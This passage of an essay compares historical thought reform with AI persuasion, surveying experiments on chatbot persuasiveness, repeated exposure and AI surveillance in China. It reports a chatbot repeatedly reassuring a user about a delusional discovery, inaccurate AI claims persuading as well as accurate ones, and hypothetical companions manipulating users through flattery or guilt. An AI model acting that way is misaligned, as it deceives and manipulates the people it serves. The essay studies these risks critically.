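| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice; around 10,000 career conversations each | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, coached | About 8 more hours, practising on the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

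The AI moved people by about 13 points, more than any of the human groups did. The best of the 275 individuals in the first two experiments, a coached debater, reached 9.9. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the human groups. These are changes in attitude on a single policy, and most of the average effect had faded when the researchers re-contacted people five to ten months later.

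The fourth experiment measured behaviour by having the canvassers and the AI ask people to give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Among the human groups, random laypeople moved opinion by 4.7 points, and elite debaters with two rounds of preparation moved it by 9.7. Going from no particular skill to about the most that anyone could hire therefore only doubled the effect. Individuals within each group hardly differed, with a typical spread of around 0.7 points. If skill made as little difference in a Chinese prison, the Party could not have gained much from better cadres. The comparison is loose, though, because Cheng's instructors had to argue with committed believers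 about their own scripture, and an instructor who didn't know the text could easily have had no effect.

### Why the AI won

Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. To see whether length and speed explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI persuaders write messages of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. The restricted AI tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than two points either way.

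The restriction lowered people's ratings of their partner's arguments and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each, but lowered their ratings of how well the partner understood them and how enjoyable it was by only six or seven. It also reduced the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. The average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect across all the groups of humans and AIs in the first two experiments.

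The number of claims cannot be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims, or 54 percent, which implies that they then made only four or five per conversation. The slowed-down AI made twelve and was no more persuasive, so the debaters may well have been more persuasive per claim. The researchers' own model weakly supports this. With all the conversations included, it estimates that humans would be 1.4 points ahead at equal numbers of claims, though a gap that small could be due to chance.

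Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that long, fast messages may have left people less time to think of objections. Their experiment cannot rule this out, because it changed length and speed together. But on either account, the AI's advantage depends on how much text it delivers. The AI lost its entire lead at 55 words a message. If it had some power over people's minds that humans lack, it should have kept part of that lead.

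Thought reform already exposed prisoners to a large volume of talk. In the experiments, the AI delivered roughly 126 words a minute, while people speak at about 150. The prisoners in Vincent's cell read aloud and argued for ten to sixteen hours a day, so they heard more words in a morning than the AI's partners read in a whole conversation. Most of what they heard was repetitive and much of it was probably stupid, and a good model would convey far more information in the same number of words. But the AI's measured advantage comes from producing text faster than people can type, and the cadres persuaded people by speaking.

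The AI does have one advantage for a propagandist, which is that inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. People were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was making things up. Cheng's instructors had to look up the passages that stumped them, but a model might do just as well in the short run by inventing a plausible passage, at least with someone who didn't know the scripture by heart.

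### Knowing the person

Cadres demanded life histories because they wanted to know where each person was vulnerable. One worry about AI companions is that they will know their users this well. So far, personal information has added little to AI persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 people and 19 models, and tried three ways of using personal information. They put each person's opinion and reasons into the model's instructions, trained models on personalised conversations, and trained a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person.

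Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than one. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points over just telling it to be persuasive. Models did worse when told to use either of two psychological techniques: recasting the issue in terms of the person's moral values, or "deep canvassing", which relies on listening and sharing personal experiences.

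The 2026 experiments fit this result. The AI's lead over humans was clear in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups examined. If much the same fact-heavy approach works on almost everybody, tailoring can add little.

However, the personal information in the 2025 experiments consisted only of an opinion score, a short explanation and, for some methods, nine facts such as age and party. Hu's cadre had a life history of up to 25,000 characters and months of observation. The experiments also compared conversations with and without a profile, and a model without one could still read and answer whatever the person wrote. These results are a good reason to worry less about demographic targeting, but they provide little evidence about a companion that has talked to someone every day for two years.

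### The cost of a million conversations

A government that wanted to give a million people two hours of individual persuasion every day would need two million hours of conversation a day from human staff. If each persuader can manage eight hours, it would need 250,000 of them working every day, plus people to train and supervise them. At the £12 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid their random laypeople, the persuaders' wages would come to £24 million a day. At the canvassers' rate, they would come to £280 million a day.

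An AI writing at the same pace as in the experiments would produce about 15,000 words per person in two hours, spread over about 51 replies. Companies charge for AI by the token, a fragment of a word, and 15,000 words is about 20,000 tokens. The model also has to process the whole conversation again before each reply. If the person writes 30 words at a time, this adds up to about 550,000 tokens of input.

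Prices differ a lot between models and change often, so this estimate uses illustrative round numbers of £20 per million tokens written and £4 per million read. Writing costs 40 pence per person per day and reading costs £2.20. For a million people, the total is £2.6 million a day, about a hundredth of the cost of the canvassers. It is also about a ninth of the cost of the laypeople, who were the cheapest human staff but much less persuasive. Most of the £2.6 million is for rereading, which providers often discount heavily.

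A government could probably pay less by running a small model itself. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues took an openly available model small enough to run on a good laptop and had it draft at least twelve replies at each turn, while a second model chose the most persuasive. This raised its effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Drafting that many replies takes more computing, but a small model needs little for each one.

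The calculation leaves out the cost of the listeners' time. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also paid the listeners about £12 an hour. At that r, two hours a day from a million people would cost another £24 million a day, nine times as much as the AI. AI has made persuaders cheap without reducing the cost of an audience. A government that does not want to pay must either force people to take part or offer them something they would choose to spend two hours a day on.

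### What the staff did besides argue

Arguing was only part of a cadre's job. The judge who questioned Vincent could have him chained or unchained. The review of Kiely's book cites the historian Frank Dikötter's view that Chinese prisons, like most others, depended in the end on "manacles, leg irons, truncheons, and firearms". Text on a screen can convey a threat or a promise, but somebody has to be able to carry it out. An AI could do some of this if a government let it decide who gets a job, a travel permit or an early release. That would change what the government controls, and the AI would not need to be persuasive.

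Staff also befriended people, which seems to have been hard to do on orders. After a study class in Cheng's province, three or four officials took responsibility for each person and visited them at home around holidays and politically sensitive dates. Zhang Jing called these visits "pressure follow-ups" and found that they made even converted people uncomfortable. Cheng's alternative centre relied on volunteers, at first 22 former members whom he had converted himself. He called the older women "Big Sister". The volunteers thought a retired headteacher on his staff was a government spy, and took some time to start calling him "Brother Qiao".

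The early stages of friendship may be easier for a chatbot than for an official. In the donation experiment, people rated the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. But those conversations lasted about ten minutes, and nobody had told the participants they might be talking to a machine. The human persuaders were also strangers to the participants, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI's lead may not hold over people the listener already knows and trusts.

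The former members could also speak from experience. One of them, whom the newspaper calls Li Zhonglan, joined a group in 1995, became a major local figure in it and broke down when the state outlawed it. When she told a newcomer that it was possible to leave and be happy, she was describing her own life. An AI can repeat her story or make up a better one, but it has no experience of leaving a group.

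Much of the work in Cheng's classes was simpler than skilled persuasion. An AI might have replaced the instructors who fell asleep over the scriptures, but the attendants were paid 100 yuan a day to eat, sleep and watch television alongside people to keep them from hurting themselves or going home.

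## Control over a person's surroundings

Captivity helps a persuader in three ways. The captive can't leave, as in Cheng's study classes, where attendants kept people from going home. He also hears no rival information, because his captors choose what he reads and whom he talks to. Finally, the people trying to change his mind control his rewards and punishments, so agreeing with them can get him food, sleep or a release date.

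A controller can have some of these forms of control without the others. A citizen of a closed country may live at home and be free to walk out of any conversation, but can read only censored material. An employee can read whatever she likes, even if her boss promotes only people who agree with him.

AI does little to stop people from leaving. Face recognition and phone records make it easier to notice that someone has left, but a police officer still has to bring them back.

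AI does much more to shut out rival information. In Vincent's cell, eight men had to police each other's talk around the clock. A language model can read every message on a network, block the unwelcome ones, and answer people's questions itself. In *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power*, Chaudhary and Penn (2024) argue that technology companies want such models to stand between users and the web. They quote Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who expects "a large language model on the front end of just about everything". Whoever controlled that model could make what people see more uniform. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't measure how this would affect anyone's beliefs. Filtering screens also can't stop people from passing on beliefs in person, as when a grandmother teaches a child to pray.

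A state that controls jobs and travel permits can already use them as rewards and punishments to get people to agree. Its problem is keeping track of who has earned what, and AI makes that easier.

### Surveillance and captivity in Xinjiang

Xinjiang, in northwestern China, is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and Kazakhs, most of them Muslim. Since 2017 the Chinese Communist Party has combined mass detention there with digital surveillance on a scale that was impossible for earlier thought reform programmes. The campaign began before chatbots could converse well, so it is a test of what detention and automated surveillance can do without automated persuasion.

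The main surveillance system was a police database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. It combined records from checkpoints, cameras and phones, and flagged people for officials to investigate. Human Rights Watch took apart the system's mobile app for a 2019 report, *China's Algorithms of Repression*, and found that it treated using too much electricity or avoiding the neighbours as suspicious. According to a leaked bulletin published in the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' *China Cables* (2019), the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, nearly two-thirds, to the camps and arrested another 706.

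This seems to have created work for officials rather than replacing them, because somebody had to visit the people on the list, question them and type the answers into the app. The region had sent 200,000 cadres to visit and watch residents since 2014, according to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2018). In October 2016 it added a campaign called "Becoming Family", which at first sent about 110,000 officials into mostly Muslim homes. By November 2018 the number had reached 1.1 million, according to Chinese state media reports cited in Amnesty International's *In-person surveillance by local government officials*.

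The officials called themselves "relatives" of the families they stayed with. According to *Violent Paternalism* (Byler, 2018), most were city dwellers from China's Han majority. They taught farmers political ideology, tested how far the farmers had assimilated to Han culture, and judged whether they belonged in the camps. The government said the programme promoted communication between ethnic groups.

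If we take the figure of 1.1 million at face value, there was about one official for every twelve Uyghurs and Kazakhs. But the officials had other jobs. If each spent five weeks a year on visits, the total would equal about 106,000 full-time staff, or one for about every 120 people. That is still a lot of people to employ on top of the cameras. Today's speech recognition could probably replace some of them, since part of their job was to listen. But a guest's report might send the host to a camp, and software could pose the same threat only if the police acted on its reports in the same way.

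The camps relied on old methods. *Comparing the Brainwashing of Uighurs With the Party's Anti-Falun Gong Campaign* (Robertson, 2018) estimated that the authorities had detained hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs, and perhaps a million. Detainees sang patriotic songs, confessed in small groups and thanked the Party. Staff assigned people who had already "transformed" to accompany and persuade the others, as in the prisons of the 1950s. Bekali, a former detainee and Kazakh citizen who had come to Xinjiang on business, said guards hung him by his wrists and held him in a room with eight other people. China Brief reports that officials also called the work "psychological counselling" and sorted detainees by how resistant they seemed.

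Outward behaviour in Xinjiang changed. The authorities banned veils and long beards, tried to stop people fasting during Ramadan, and made Muslim shopkeepers sell alcohol. The government also points out that the region has had no terrorist attacks since the end of 2016. But fear of detention would deter most people from wearing a veil, growing a long beard or committing violence, whatever they believed.

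Much less is known about what people in Xinjiang now think. Independent researchers can't interview them safely, and the former detainees who speak abroad are a selected group, as Lifton's refugees in Hong Kong were. Local officials report the percentage of people they have transformed, but they have quotas to meet. In December 2019 the regional government announced that everyone in the camps had "graduated", but outsiders couldn't tell from this what those people believed.

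A few accounts suggest that the lessons backfired. A guard in the city of Hotan told detainees that Uyghur women had historically been promiscuous and gone without underwear. One of the men listening later said he felt humiliated and furious whenever he remembered it. The China Project's *Hosting the hostage* judges that the homestays are unlikely to make Uyghurs trust the Party more, though this is an opinion, not a measured result. Xinjiang therefore shows that a rich state with modern surveillance can make millions of people comply, but what share of them it converted is unknown.

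### What Chinese authorities have used newer AI for

Language models have since given the authorities tools that they lacked in 2017. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch reported on a leaked collection of 133,000 pieces of Chinese text assembled for an AI censorship system. Its builders instructed a language model to flag anything sensitive about politics, social life or the military. The examples included a complaint about police extorting business owners and a post about rural poverty. A keyword filter would miss many posts like these because they need not contain any forbidden word. The files did not show who had built the system.

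In October 2025, OpenAI reported another case, in which a user it suspected of working for a Chinese government body had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system to track Uyghurs' travel. The system would compare transport bookings with police records and send warnings. OpenAI did not know whether anyone had built it.

*The Party's AI*, which the Australian Strategic Policy Institute published in December 2025, describes the use of AI throughout the criminal justice system, from street cameras to "smart prisons" that monitor inmates. It also describes work on language models for Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages. These models would let officials follow conversations in languages that few of them understand, and would replace some of the listening that visitors did in Uyghur homes.

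All of these systems find people or filter what they say. Since August 2023, China has also required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so a student who asks about the Tiananmen protests will probably get a refusal or the official account. This is a fairly passive kind of ideological education, since the student has to ask. An AI tutor designed to convert a particular prisoner, adjusting its arguments over months, would be much closer to what the cadres did, and it would be technically easy to build. If a prison already uses one, the results would be very informative.

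### Does pressure get in the way of belief?

In Xinjiang, as in the prisons of the 1950s, the authorities backed their lessons with threats. A theory that the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 gives one reason to expect this to fail. According to the theory, people feel an unpleasant tension, called cognitive dissonance, when two things they know about themselves conflict. Someone who says "I support the Party" while privately opposing it can relieve the tension by starting to support the Party. But if a guard was holding a club at the time, the threat explains the statement, so the speaker feels little tension and has less reason to change their mind.

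*Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) expresses the idea as a ratio. Let *D* be the total weight of everything that clashes with the statement, and *C* the total weight of everything that fits with having made it, including bribes and threats. Dissonance then depends on *D* / (*D* + *C*). As an invented example, if *D* is 4, the ratio is 0.8 with a small bribe (*C* = 1) and 0.2 with a large one (*C* = 16). More pressure means less dissonance, so opinions should change most when the pressure is only just enough to make the person speak.

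To test this, Festinger and Carlsmith had Stanford students spend half an hour loading spools onto a tray and another half hour turning pegs. The experimenter then claimed to be short of an assistant and offered some of the students either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, who was actually a student the researchers had hired, that the tasks had been fun. Afterwards, an interviewer who did not know what anyone had been paid asked the students to rate how enjoyable the tasks were, from −5 to +5.

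Students who had not told the lie averaged −0.45. Those who had told it for $20 averaged −0.05, and those who had told it for $1 averaged +1.35. The smaller payment had changed opinions more, as the theory predicted. But each group had only 20 students, after the researchers dropped 11 others for reasons such as suspicion or refusing the money.

Later experiments mostly varied how free people felt to refuse, rather than how much they were paid. Researchers asked students to write an essay against their own views, and either reminded them that they could refuse or just told them to do it. They expected the students who felt free to change their minds more. A well-known 1983 study with ten students in each group found a very large effect.

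Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues repeated that design in 39 laboratories across 19 countries and recruited 4,898 people (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 2024). In most laboratories, students had to write in favor of higher tuition fees at their own university. They rated the policy from 1 to 9 before and after writing, and a comparison group wrote about something else.

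| Group | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Change in support for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, reminded they could refuse | 6.50 | +1.00 |
| Argued for the policy, told to do it | 4.44 | +0.97 |
| Wrote about other topics, reminded they could refuse | 6.91 | +0.47 |

Arguing for higher fees made students about half a point more favourable to the increase than writing about something else did. Whether they felt free to refuse made no detectable difference. Even after arguing for higher fees, those who had felt free to refuse averaged only 2.60 out of 9, so most students still firmly opposed the increase.

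Some critics replied that the students who were given an order had not really felt forced, since they rated their freedom near the middle of the scale. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), who had also worked on the replication, answered in *When Replication Fails* that nine earlier studies had reported even more freedom in their "low choice" groups and had still counted as support for the theory. Pauer and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* and found that the students who felt freer had changed their minds more. That correlation might have another cause, since students who strongly oppose higher fees may feel less free when writing in favour of them and may also be harder to persuade.

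The critics' point matters more for applying the results to prisons than for testing the theory. The least free students in the replication were still sitting in a cubicle at their own university with nothing to fear, so the results are little help in judging how imprisonment affects belief. They do remove some of the experimental support for the claim that acting against one's views can change those views only if one feels free. Sleegers and colleagues agree that they have not refuted dissonance theory as a whole, which researchers have tested in several other ways.

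The coercion explanation can still hold without it, since frightened people still hide their doubts and humiliated people may come to hate whoever humiliated them. The ratio was never a very good guide to thought reform, because it wrongly implies that Hu Wei-han, who faced milder pressure, would change his mind more than Vincent.

The surviving result, which is slightly encouraging for a controller, is that making people argue for a position can shift their attitudes a little, even when they have not chosen to do it. One explanation is that people persuade themselves by thinking of reasons. Festinger and Carlsmith mention earlier experiments in which people who improvised a speech against their own views changed more than people who read one out or listened to one. The cadres had prisoners and students produce such arguments every day. An AI could set and mark these exercises for millions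 of people, but those people could also avoid the thinking by asking an AI to write their answers.

### A movement whose members could leave

New religious movements offer evidence about how far a group can influence people it does not confine. In the 1970s the Unification Church of the Korean evangelist Sun Myung Moon recruited young Westerners who gave up their careers, sold things on the street for long hours and married strangers whom Moon had chosen for them. Many parents concluded that the Church had brainwashed their children, and some paid to have their adult sons and daughters kidnapped and "deprogrammed". Yet Barker (2018) recalls in *The Unification Church* that the Church probably never had more than a few thousand members in the West, or more than a few hundred in Britain.

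The sociologist Eileen Barker studied 1,017 people who began the Church's workshops in London in 1979. *Conversion and "Brainwashing" in New Religious Movements* (Anthony and Robbins, 2004) summarises what happened to them. The ranges in the first rows also include the psychiatrist Marc Galanter's study of 104 potential recruits in Los Angeles.

| Stage | Share of those at the first workshop |
|---|---|
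| Two-day workshop | 100% |
| Seven-day workshop | 29–30% |
| 21-day workshop | 17–18% |
| Joined as a full-time member | 8–9% |
| Still full-time after one year | 5% |
| Still full-time after two years | 4% |

Barker estimated that only about one in a hundred people whom members approached on the street agreed to attend a workshop. That would mean about four lasting members per 10,000 people approached. About half of those who joined left within two years, mostly without help from deprogrammers.

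The 4 percent of people at a first workshop who stayed in the Church is still a large share, considering how much the Church asked of them. By coincidence, 4 percent of Lifton's Western prisoners also remained convinced three or four years after release. The comparison is rough because Barker's subjects had chosen to attend and Lifton's were captives. Those who stayed in the Church also still lived and worked with other members, whereas Father Simon kept his Communist beliefs among people who disliked them. But the Church kept these members without holding them captive, which is hard to explain if this kind of change requires captivity.

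Barker's comparisons also fit the stability explanation. Joiners had a more religious upbringing than the general population and were more likely to say they had wanted to improve the world. Lonely, drifting people, who might seem the easiest to manipulate, tended either not to join or to leave soon after joining. Barker thought the Church's teachings attracted many of its recruits, so some had probably found a group that already suited them.

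### Changing beliefs or raising the cost of leaving

The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki thought this debate had looked at the wrong stage. In *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998), he used "brainwashing" for a process that happens after people join a group and makes it much harder for them to leave. A member may have given up a job, lost touch with old friends and married inside the movement. They might stay after losing faith, just as people stay in bad marriages. If so, we could learn little from a low recruitment rate about how much power the group has over those who remain.

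Anthony and Robbins reject this reading. Zablocki had cited Lifton and Schein as forerunners, but Anthony and Robbins argue that those writers' books could not be about keeping members in, because none of the people they studied had joined a Communist organisation before thought reform began. They also point to the constant turnover in these movements. Zablocki (2005), replying to a longer critique by Anthony, divided it into 98 propositions and concluded that none was at once critical, relevant and correct. He denied having said that members lose their free will, and argued that a group can make leaving harder while its members still choose whether to leave.

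Neither Anthony nor Zablocki was neutral. Anthony had worked as a consultant or expert witness in more than forty legal cases involving brainwashing claims, and Zablocki was evaluating the work of his own critic. But they disagreed less about the facts than their tone suggests. Barker's figures show that about half the people who joined were able to leave, but can't show why the other half stayed.

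People who find it hard to leave a group can also have changed their beliefs. Zablocki himself defines a fully committed member as someone who acts on the group's goals even when nobody is watching, which goes beyond a fear of leaving. Researchers can separate the two by looking at what former members believe once they have built another life. If they stayed only because leaving was hard, they should drop the doctrine quickly.

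An AI companion could become harder to leave without changing the user's opinions. Closing an app is easy, but a user who has confided in one companion for two years might lose the only listener who knows the whole story. A company could exploit this by making its companion act hurt when the user tries to say goodbye, or by refusing to let users take their conversation history elsewhere. A user who stays for these reasons might still ignore everything the companion says about politics.

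### Chatbot users who came to hold delusions

Since 2025, journalists and doctors have described heavy chatbot users who came to believe that they had made a historic discovery, that they lived in a simulation, or that the chatbot was a conscious being with a mission for them. Nobody held these people captive, and some had no known history of mental illness.

In August 2025, The New York Times published a detailed account of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto who had asked ChatGPT a simple question about the number pi. Over the next three weeks, he became convinced that he and the chatbot had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet, and he contacted security agencies to warn them. Brooks asked the chatbot more than fifty times whether the discovery was real, and each time it reassured him.

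Cases like this are the best evidence that conversation with a machine can produce drastic changes in belief without any coercion. But journalists hear about the worst cases, so we also need to know how common such cases are. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company claimed 800 million weekly users at the time, so this would be about 560,000 people.

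That number doesn't measure how many people became delusional because of ChatGPT, since many of the people it counts would have been ill anyway. According to the World Health Organization, schizophrenia alone affects about 0.3 percent of people, so 0.07 percent would not be surprising even if chatbots did no harm. Chatbots could also do a great deal of harm without making the figure look unusual, because the software catches only symptoms that show up in a conversation. A better test would compare the rate of new cases among heavy chatbot users with the rate among similar people who hardly use chatbots.

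These cases also differ greatly from thought reform. Brooks's chatbot encouraged an idea that had grown out of his own questions and that he had every reason to enjoy. OpenAI had not chosen that belief for him. A cadre had to move people towards a doctrine that somebody else had chosen and that many of them disliked. That is much harder than agreeing with a person for three weeks, so the delusion cases do not show that a chatbot could turn a committed Catholic into a Communist. They would be more worrying if a company or government could gradually steer the process by having the chatbot flatter users most when they drifted in the desired direction.

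### Asking a second AI

People who talk to a chatbot can usually consult another one. Vincent's cellmates all repeated the same line, but someone who doubts ChatGPT can open Google's Gemini in a few seconds. Brooks recovered by describing his discovery to Gemini, which told him that the chance it was real was close to zero. When he then confronted ChatGPT, it replied that the story was false.

A second AI is probably a good defence for people curious enough to use one, especially since the companies compete and would be glad to catch each other's mistakes. But it works much less well if the second AI starts from the first one's account. The New York Times gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude parts of Brooks's long conversation with ChatGPT and asked them to continue it. Both went along with the delusion much as ChatGPT had. Gemini had helped Brooks himself because he asked it a fresh question.

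Rival systems may also share the same bias. Chaudhary and Penn cite a warning that if many products are built on a few models, one perspective could spread through all of them. A government can cause this deliberately by licensing only systems that follow its line, as China's rules do. Students there can compare several domestic chatbots and get the official account of Tiananmen from each. They would need to bypass the country's internet controls to find a different answer, and police in Xinjiang treated the software used for this as grounds for suspicion.

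Even where every system is available, people have to want a second opinion. Vincent was too afraid to call the inspector. Someone who loves an AI companion has nothing to fear from asking another chatbot about it, but may not want to hear the answer. Brooks asked Gemini only after three weeks, when the experts he had written to had not replied.

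## Time and repeated exposure

Allan Brooks talked to ChatGPT for three weeks before asking Gemini for a second opinion. Thought reform usually lasted months or years, but even that may have been too short if the scarcity explanation is right. Whether AI could change that depends on whose time was limited.

Thought reform requires staff time, which is the hours that interrogators, instructors and cellmates spend on each person, and AI makes those hours cheap. It also requires the subject's time, both the hours a person can spend listening and the years over which their views might shift, and better AI doesn't increase either. AI lets a persuader deliver much more text or argument in a given time, but the subject still has to take it in. Most adults read about 240 words a minute, which is less than twice as fast as people speak.

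An hour a day with an AI companion for three years adds up to about as many hours as Hu Wei-han would have spent in four months of intensive study. But in three years the user may lose a parent, change jobs or fall out with their friends, and a patient persuader could wait for such a moment.

### Whether longer treatment converted more people

Hu's six-month course at the revolutionary university came to roughly 1,800 hours, at ten hours of study a day. Prison reform took much longer. Vincent's three years would come to nearly 11,000 hours at the same pace. The camps in Korea seriously tried to convert their prisoners for only about half a year.

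The prisons seem to have converted a larger share of people than the camps did, but they also applied far more pressure and held a different kind of person.

Comparing prisoners held for different lengths of time would not help much either. Prisoners expected to go home sooner if they made progress. To the extent that they were right, those who resisted most were held longest, so longer imprisonment could be associated with less conversion even if every extra month had some effect.

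Compliance came quickly. Vincent gave in within days, and over three more years of treatment his captors got a better confession from him but did not convert him.

The Party's survey of teachers suggests slower change over a longer period, with the "progressive" share growing by about four percentage points a year. But teachers had six years to learn which behaviour officials wanted.

Selection can also make long exposure look more powerful than it is. About half of the people who reached the Unification Church's 21-day workshop went on to join, probably in large part because uninterested people had already left. Comparisons of two-year users of an AI companion with new users will have the same selection problem.

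### How the effects of sessions could add up

Suppose one conversation moves a person 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect of many conversations depends on how much each later one adds and how much the person forgets in between. The table shows the total change under three simple assumptions.

| Assumption | 1 session | 2 sessions | 5 sessions | 20 sessions | Long after stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
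| Each session adds half as much as the one before | 4 | 6 | 7.75 | 8 | 8 |
| Each session adds 4, but half of the total fades before the next | 4 | 6 | 7.75 | 8 | 0 |
| Each session adds 4 and nothing fades | 4 | 8 | 20 | 80 | 80 |

If each session adds half as much as the one before, the total effect never exceeds twice that of the first session, however many sessions there are. If each session adds as much as the first, the total keeps growing until the person reaches the end of the scale.

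If each conversation adds a fraction *r* of what the previous one added, the total effect cannot exceed the first effect multiplied by 1/(1 − *r*). The limit is twice the first effect when *r* is 0.5, ten times when it is 0.9, and a hundred times when it is 0.99. Measuring the effect of a single conversation, even perfectly, gives no information about *r*, so we can't use it to predict the effect of a thousand.

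The first two rows are identical until the sessions stop, but only the first describes anything like conversion. To tell them apart, researchers have to measure people again long after the sessions end.

### Repeated messages and long conversations

Studies of repeated messages mostly find diminishing returns. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, but when the psychologists Aumyo Hassan and Sarah Barber showed people trivia statements up to 27 times, the second viewing raised the ratings most. In 1979, John Cacioppo and Richard Petty played students the same persuasive message one, three or five times, and agreement rose at first and then fell. A chatbot has an advantage here because it can make a new argument every day.

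Even within one conversation, people seem to shift their beliefs early. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their belief after each message from an AI persuader in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. Of the 84 people whose ratings they grouped, 44 barely changed their ratings. The other 40 shifted substantially near the start and then moved partly back. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) describes a similar pattern in longer chats, where people changed their stance less and less often and had mostly settled by the twenty-first turn.

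If half the people in an experiment never change their minds, the average effect can level off because everyone who can be persuaded already has been. More sessions with the rest would then achieve little.

### Trials lasting several weeks

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,080 conversations between AI models and 770 Italian adults, who each had one ten-turn chat a week for four weeks. Each person kept the same model and the same topic throughout, which was climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. After every chat, they rated from 1 to 100 how convinced they still were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

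The paper presents the data but does not report how these ratings changed from week to week. Analysing them could show whether participants thought the fourth chat affected them less than the first. It couldn't show much more, because the study had no comparison group without conversations, and the models were instructed to point out fallacies rather than argue for a particular position. Fewer than a third of the 2,644 people who registered are in the final data, so those who found the chats irritating may be missing.

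The best test of repeated political persuasion comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week about anything they liked.

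Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up. At the end, a randomly chosen group of people who had used the ordinary chatbot had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved their opinion by 0.49 points, about ten times as much.

This is strong evidence against the popular fear that a company could shift its users' politics with a few discreet remarks. It is weaker evidence about repetition, because participants saw so little about basic income. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was meant to persuade never saw a mention. Participants averaged two or three conversations that mentioned basic income, each with around 54 words about it, for a total of 100 to 160 words in eight weeks. The single open conversation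 contained 212.

The chatbot had plenty of time with participants, but could spend very little of it on persuasion without becoming annoying. Even its few persuasive remarks made participants slightly more likely to call it biased and less willing to keep using it.

The effect may also fade with time. It was about three times the overall average among people who had an opportunity for such a conversation in the day before the final survey. Velez and colleagues warn against treating this as causal, since these people may differ from the rest, but we would expect this pattern if the effect of each remark wore off within days.

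### What a month of daily chats changed

Repetition had a clearer effect on what people thought of AI itself. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults chat with an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal workings to make it warmer or colder. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences.

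After a month of conversations, people who had talked to a warm version of the AI agreed more strongly that AI really is conscious than people who had talked to a cold version, by 4.9 points on a 100-point scale. In a separate study of 1,506 people who had chatted only once, the difference was 0.9 points, which could be due to chance. This comparison is the best evidence that repeated conversation can change a belief that a single conversation does not. But the people who chatted once answered the final survey a month later, so an initial effect may have faded by then.

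The warm model's advantage also shrank. People initially found it 11 points more engaging than the cold one, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session. Over the same weeks, they reported growing sadness when their conversations ended. Attachment might therefore keep people using a companion even after they find it less engaging.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports another trial, conducted with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Over that time, the share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent. (People could choose both.) The share choosing AI rose by nearly 12 percentage points among those assigned to personal topics but hardly changed among those assigned to impersonal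 topics.

An effect like this may not take a month. In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues had people discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70 percent of those who talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46 percent of those who talked to a human. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because the alternative to the AI here was a stranger and people answered immediately, but 28 conversations clearly did not have 28 times the effect of one.

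These changes are small, and they are in people's stated preferences, not in whether they drop their friends. But they would matter to a controller, because someone who confides less in other people hears fewer objections.

There is little sign so far that a chatbot gains influence faster when it remembers its user. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people had five daily conversations of 15 to 20 minutes about relationships. Some talked to a chatbot that had summaries of their earlier chats or a profile based on a survey, and others to one that had no information about them. How close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it depended more on repetition than on personalisation. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues easily noticed when the model remembered them, but its memory made little difference to most outcomes. However, a few weeks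 of small talk may not give a model much worth remembering.

### Whether repeated persuasion spreads to new questions

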